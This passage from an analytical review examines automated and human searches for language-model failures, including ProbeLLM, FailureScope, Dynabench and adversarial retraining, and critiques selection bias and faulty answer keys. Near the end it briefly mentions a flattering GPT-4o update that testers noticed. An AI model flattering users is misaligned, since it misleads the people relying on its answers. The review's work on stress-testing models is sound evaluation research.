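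Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps of their search on each of 12 models. Error rates on the five sets of questions were 31–46% for gpt-oss-20b and 71–90% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's failures in the search formed 19 groups, compared with only four for its failures on the original benchmarks. This detail is helpful, but across five of the models, 32–51% of the cases didn't fit into any group.

Newer OpenAI models had fewer groups of errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75% and 16 groups, while GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 29% and five groups, one of them about a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Some of this decline is expected, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer to group. But the oldest and newest of four Mistral models both had 16 groups, even though the error rate fell from 81% to 57%.

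*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) also groups failures but does not search for new ones. The method starts with 2,664 items from six existing benchmarks and keeps the 1,253 that at least one of four recent models failed. It then groups these mainly by which of 18 models failed them. A tester can then try a new model on a few items from each group to see where it is weak. With 50 items, the resulting ranking of weaknesses agreed with the ranking from all the items at 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for 50 random items and 0.64 for 50 items spread evenly across the benchmarks. With 100 items, the method's agreement was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for spreading items across the benchmarks, so its advantage is limited to small tests.

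More seriously, the four recent models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, all failed the same 356 of 500 MMLU questions, according to Saban's figures. This means none of them could have scored above 29%, yet OpenAI reported 90% on MMLU for the older gpt-oss-120b. The four also all failed 453 of 500 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. A scoring fault is much more likely than the models lacking this much basic knowledge. These two benchmarks supply three-quarters of the items that Saban grouped, so labels such as "Astronomy Gaps" may reflect scoring errors more than gaps in the models' knowledge.

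### Error rates on selected questions

An error rate of 38% on questions that a program chose because they were likely to cause errors doesn't mean that a model is wrong about 38% of Wikipedia. Nor does it allow a fair comparison between models. In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 paragraphs, 10,000 are about one subject that two models know badly. The models do very differently on everything else:

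| | Failures in the weak subject | Failures elsewhere | True error rate | Error rate once the search settles in the weak subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8,000 of 10,000 | 2,000 of 90,000 | 10% | 80% |
| Model B | 8,000 of 10,000 | 20,000 of 90,000 | 28% | 80% |

A random sample would show that Model B is wrong almost three times as often, while the search would show no difference. Only the first batch of 40 paragraphs in Stochastic Error Ascent resembles a random sample. Publishing that batch's error rate separately would require no extra testing, but 40 paragraphs would give only a rough estimate. A larger sample drawn from a reference list would be better.

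Selection also makes it hard to tell which subjects are weakest, because the search tests more questions in areas where it has already found errors. Song and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were concentrated in culture and the arts. This fits users' complaints that gpt-oss knew little about popular culture, but the concentration may just reflect where the search happened to test most. They acknowledge that the starting paragraphs affect what the search finds.

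### Gaps with no neighbours

Some gaps are isolated. A model might know nearly everything about a composer but not where she studied, because the few documents that mention it were missing from the training data. A search that moves from one error to similar paragraphs is unlikely to find such a gap, because the model makes few related errors that would lead to it.

Even if such a search reached an isolated gap, it would soon leave. Outside the weak subject in the example, Model A fails only 2% of paragraphs and Model B 22%. The neighbours of an error there will usually have an average error rate far below 50%, so Stochastic Error Ascent will stop searching nearby. This makes sense for finding as many errors as possible within a budget. But Model B has 20,000 failures scattered across other subjects, more than twice as many as in its weak subject, and the search would miss nearly all of them.

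ProbeLLM reduces this problem by reserving part of its search for new topics. However, an isolated error it finds will probably fit no group, so someone who reads only the group descriptions won't see it.

In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model to ask questions about photographs that another model will get wrong. The questioner earns a smaller reward if a question resembles earlier failures on the same photograph or starts in the same way as many earlier questions. They also tried simply fine-tuning the questioner on failures from existing benchmarks. This raised the share of valid questions that the other model got wrong from 32% to 37%, but the number of skills the questions covered fell from 109 to 99.

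Better predictions might also help a search jump to distant errors. Song and colleagues trained a small model to predict which questions another model would fail, but its predictions were right less than 70% of the time.

### Mistakes in the answer key

When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail. An ordinary benchmark with a few errors in its key is still usable, but an automated search for failures tends to collect these errors and then generate more questions like them.

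Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers to be correct. If the other 6.4% are wrong and GPT-5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, these false errors would account for more than a fifth of its 29% error rate. The share of false errors will increase as models improve, unless the answer keys improve too.

The error rates ProbeLLM finds also depend on which model writes the questions. Four models had an average error rate of 40% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 55% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that a stronger question writer exposes more failures, but Llama 3.3 is the older and probably weaker of the two. It may have written more questions with wrong reference answers. Having people check a sample from each writer would show whether it did.

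Song and colleagues had five college students compare the answers to 1,000 random questions with the paragraphs they came from. The students found every answer in its paragraph and judged them all correct. This is good evidence that GPT-4o seldom miscopies a paragraph, but the check could miss errors in Wikipedia itself and questions that make no sense without the paragraph. AutoBencher also takes its questions from Wikipedia, and its reviewers found errors in 6.7% of the history questions and 7.2% of the science questions. One of its published examples asks for the carbon isotope ratio "of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal", which is hard to understand without the article. The students' perfect result may therefore mean that their check was too narrow.

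Tasks that a model invents have no source to check against. In one failure that Lu and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o was asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat", but it left "Dog" in place. A program that followed the steps literally would do the same, because the second step turns "dog" into "Dog". In an example they present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning, GPT-4o describes an impossible object that appears to be 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side. People in a survey considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid, but these two examples suggest that some respondents didn't check the tasks carefully.

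Automated searches also mostly miss knowledge that is hard to score, because they need an answer key. AutoBencher takes its answers from articles or calculations, and Huang and colleagues limit their search to questions with definite answers. Automated Capability Discovery includes creative writing, which GPT-4o grades, but GPT-4o's grades matched people's less well on tasks that people considered very difficult. Jain and colleagues found that people agreed with their automated judge only 75% of the time about whether an answer was wrong, even for questions about ordinary photographs. Expert rubrics would be a better answer key for some hard-to-score tasks, but a search that writes thousands of new tasks would need a new rubric for each.

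### People who look for failures

People can also search for failures. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a website where people try to write examples that a model gets wrong but other people would get right. The writer sees the model's response immediately and can try again. Other people check the examples the model gets wrong, and researchers use those examples to train a better model for the next round.

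This can reveal weaknesses that a standard test misses. In earlier work that the site built on, models that scored above 90% on ordinary tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no more than 50% on examples from the later rounds. Kiela and colleagues say they are more interested in the worst case than the average one, so this low score isn't an estimate of how often the models fail in everyday use.

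Searching by hand gets harder as models improve. In the later rounds, fewer than one in ten attempts by paid online workers produced a confirmed error. Kiela and colleagues expected trained linguists to become essential. Jain and colleagues note that people tend to ask about whatever stands out in a picture and overlook the details, which a program can examine without getting tired.

Experts who test a model however they like have two advantages over these programs. They can use knowledge that isn't on Wikipedia, such as the unpublished laboratory procedures that scientists supplied for OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. They can also notice that something is wrong without an answer key, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

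Such an impression is hard to count and can easily be overruled, as it was by OpenAI. Two experts may also explore different subjects, so the number of faults they report can't be used to compare models. An expert could make a search more useful by describing a suspected weakness and having a program write many variations on it, provided that someone can check the answers.

### After retraining

Developers can train a model on the errors a search finds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of repeating this process for 20 rounds. Three groups of workers wrote statements about the same ten passages, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without seeing a model's answers, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers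 retrained after every round.

The workers fooled the retrained model less and less often. After 20 rounds, it also made 26% fewer errors on a separate test than a model trained on the first group's statements. Experts had written this test without trying to fool any model, so the improvement went beyond the tricks the workers had found. For the first four rounds, however, the first group's ordinary statements were better training data. Wallace and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a single round of training helped only on tests designed to fool models.

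The improvement may still have been limited to the ten passages that both the training examples and the test covered. The model was also tiny by current standards. Kiela and colleagues describe similar projects in which retraining removed some blind spots but people kept finding others.

Huang and colleagues retrained more recent models on a mix of errors that ProbeLLM had found and questions the models had answered correctly. Performance on error-prone questions improved until the training set reached about 150–200 examples, then fell slightly. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. The error-prone questions also came from ProbeLLM, so the result shows that developers can fix the kinds of errors a search finds, but not whether the models would do better in a new search.

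The effect of the repair also depends on the cause of the error. Many wrong answers in these searches may come from failure to recall facts the model has learned, and training on some of those errors could improve recall of other facts. If the model never learned the facts, teaching it one of them will usually do little for the rest. None of these searches separates the two causes, but a tester could by repeating each failed question with stronger hints.

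A stricter test of retraining would use two other sets of questions. One would come from a fresh search with different starting paragraphs. The other would be a random sample from the whole field, which the model would answer both before and after retraining. Suppose a model lacks 20,000 facts in a field, and a developer corrects all 800 errors that a search has found. If nothing else improves, the original errors disappear, but the model still lacks 19,200 facts, or 96% of what it lacked before.
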